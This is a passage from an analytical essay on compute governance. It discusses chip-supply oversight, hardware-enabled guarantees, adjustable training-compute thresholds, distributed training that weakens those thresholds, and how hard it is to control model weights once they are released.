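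Oversight would still be possible with a second supply chain. China has few advanced fabs and their owners are known, so inspectors could count their output too if Beijing agreed. Barnett cites the precedent of the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections even though each built its own missiles and neither could cut off the other's supply. But Washington would lose the ability to impose oversight through its control of supply. It would have to negotiate, and offer inspections of its own data centres in return.

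Trust would be a problem for the tools as well. A government that has spent years evading American controls is unlikely to accept a lock that an American company designed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest fitting two security processors to each device, one from each bloc, and shutting the device down if they disagree. International staff would also oversee production and test a random sample of finished devices. The chance of catching at least one sabotaged device is:

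chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share tested)^(number sabotaged)

Testing one device in a thousand gives a 63% chance of detecting sabotage if 1,000 devices have been sabotaged, and a more than 99% chance if 5,000 have. China could take part in such a scheme only if it could make its own trustworthy security chips. These are much simpler than AI processors, so a Chinese chip industry well behind the leading edge would help this kind of oversight more than hurt it.

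### What concentration cannot fix

Even if every advanced chip came from one fab, a limit on training runs would need constant revision. American officials had to keep raising the limit on supercomputers because ordinary machines became faster. A regulator must raise the limit on training as developers use more compute if the goal is to catch only the largest models, but lower it as algorithms improve if the goal is to prevent a particular dangerous capability.

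Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose adjusting the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than before. The European Commission can already change its threshold without full parliamentary approval. Neither solves the practical problem that a lower limit brings more and smaller clusters under the rule. The time before a capability comes within reach of a small cluster is:

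years = ln (operations needed today ÷ operations the cluster can perform in a year) ÷ ln (yearly gain in efficiency)

If a capability takes 10²⁷ operations to train today and algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, a cluster of 100 H100s will be able to train a model with that capability in about six years. At tenfold it would take about three years, and at sixtyfold, the top of the range that Barnett cites, about 20 months. Chips that count their own operations would need five and a half to eight years to become common, so they might arrive after the limit they were meant to enforce had stopped working. Barnett would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, perhaps by tracking and interviewing researchers, but control over chip factories does not help with that.

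The loss matters less if only the most capable models are dangerous, because whoever has the most compute will probably still be the one to train them. If models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, the loss matters a great deal, because many developers will eventually reach that level.

Developers can also divide a training run among many sites. At the rate used above, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 63 sites with 128 H100s each for a year, if dividing the work doesn't reduce efficiency. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of about 128, with fast links within each group but very slow links to anything outside it. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not exchange the much larger amounts of data that training requires.

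Newer training methods weaken this idea by exchanging data less often. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the sites synchronised once every 38 minutes. Nobody yet knows whether these methods can train models that match the most advanced ones. A developer could also split a training run among cloud companies so that no single company sees enough to report, much as money launderers divide large deposits.

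Once a dangerous model exists, control over chip production helps very little. The largest models that anyone can download take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a few GPUs can run one. Barnett notes that a developer makes many copies during normal training, and that nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Monitoring would have to cover every small cluster that could run the model, including those built from chips sold years earlier.
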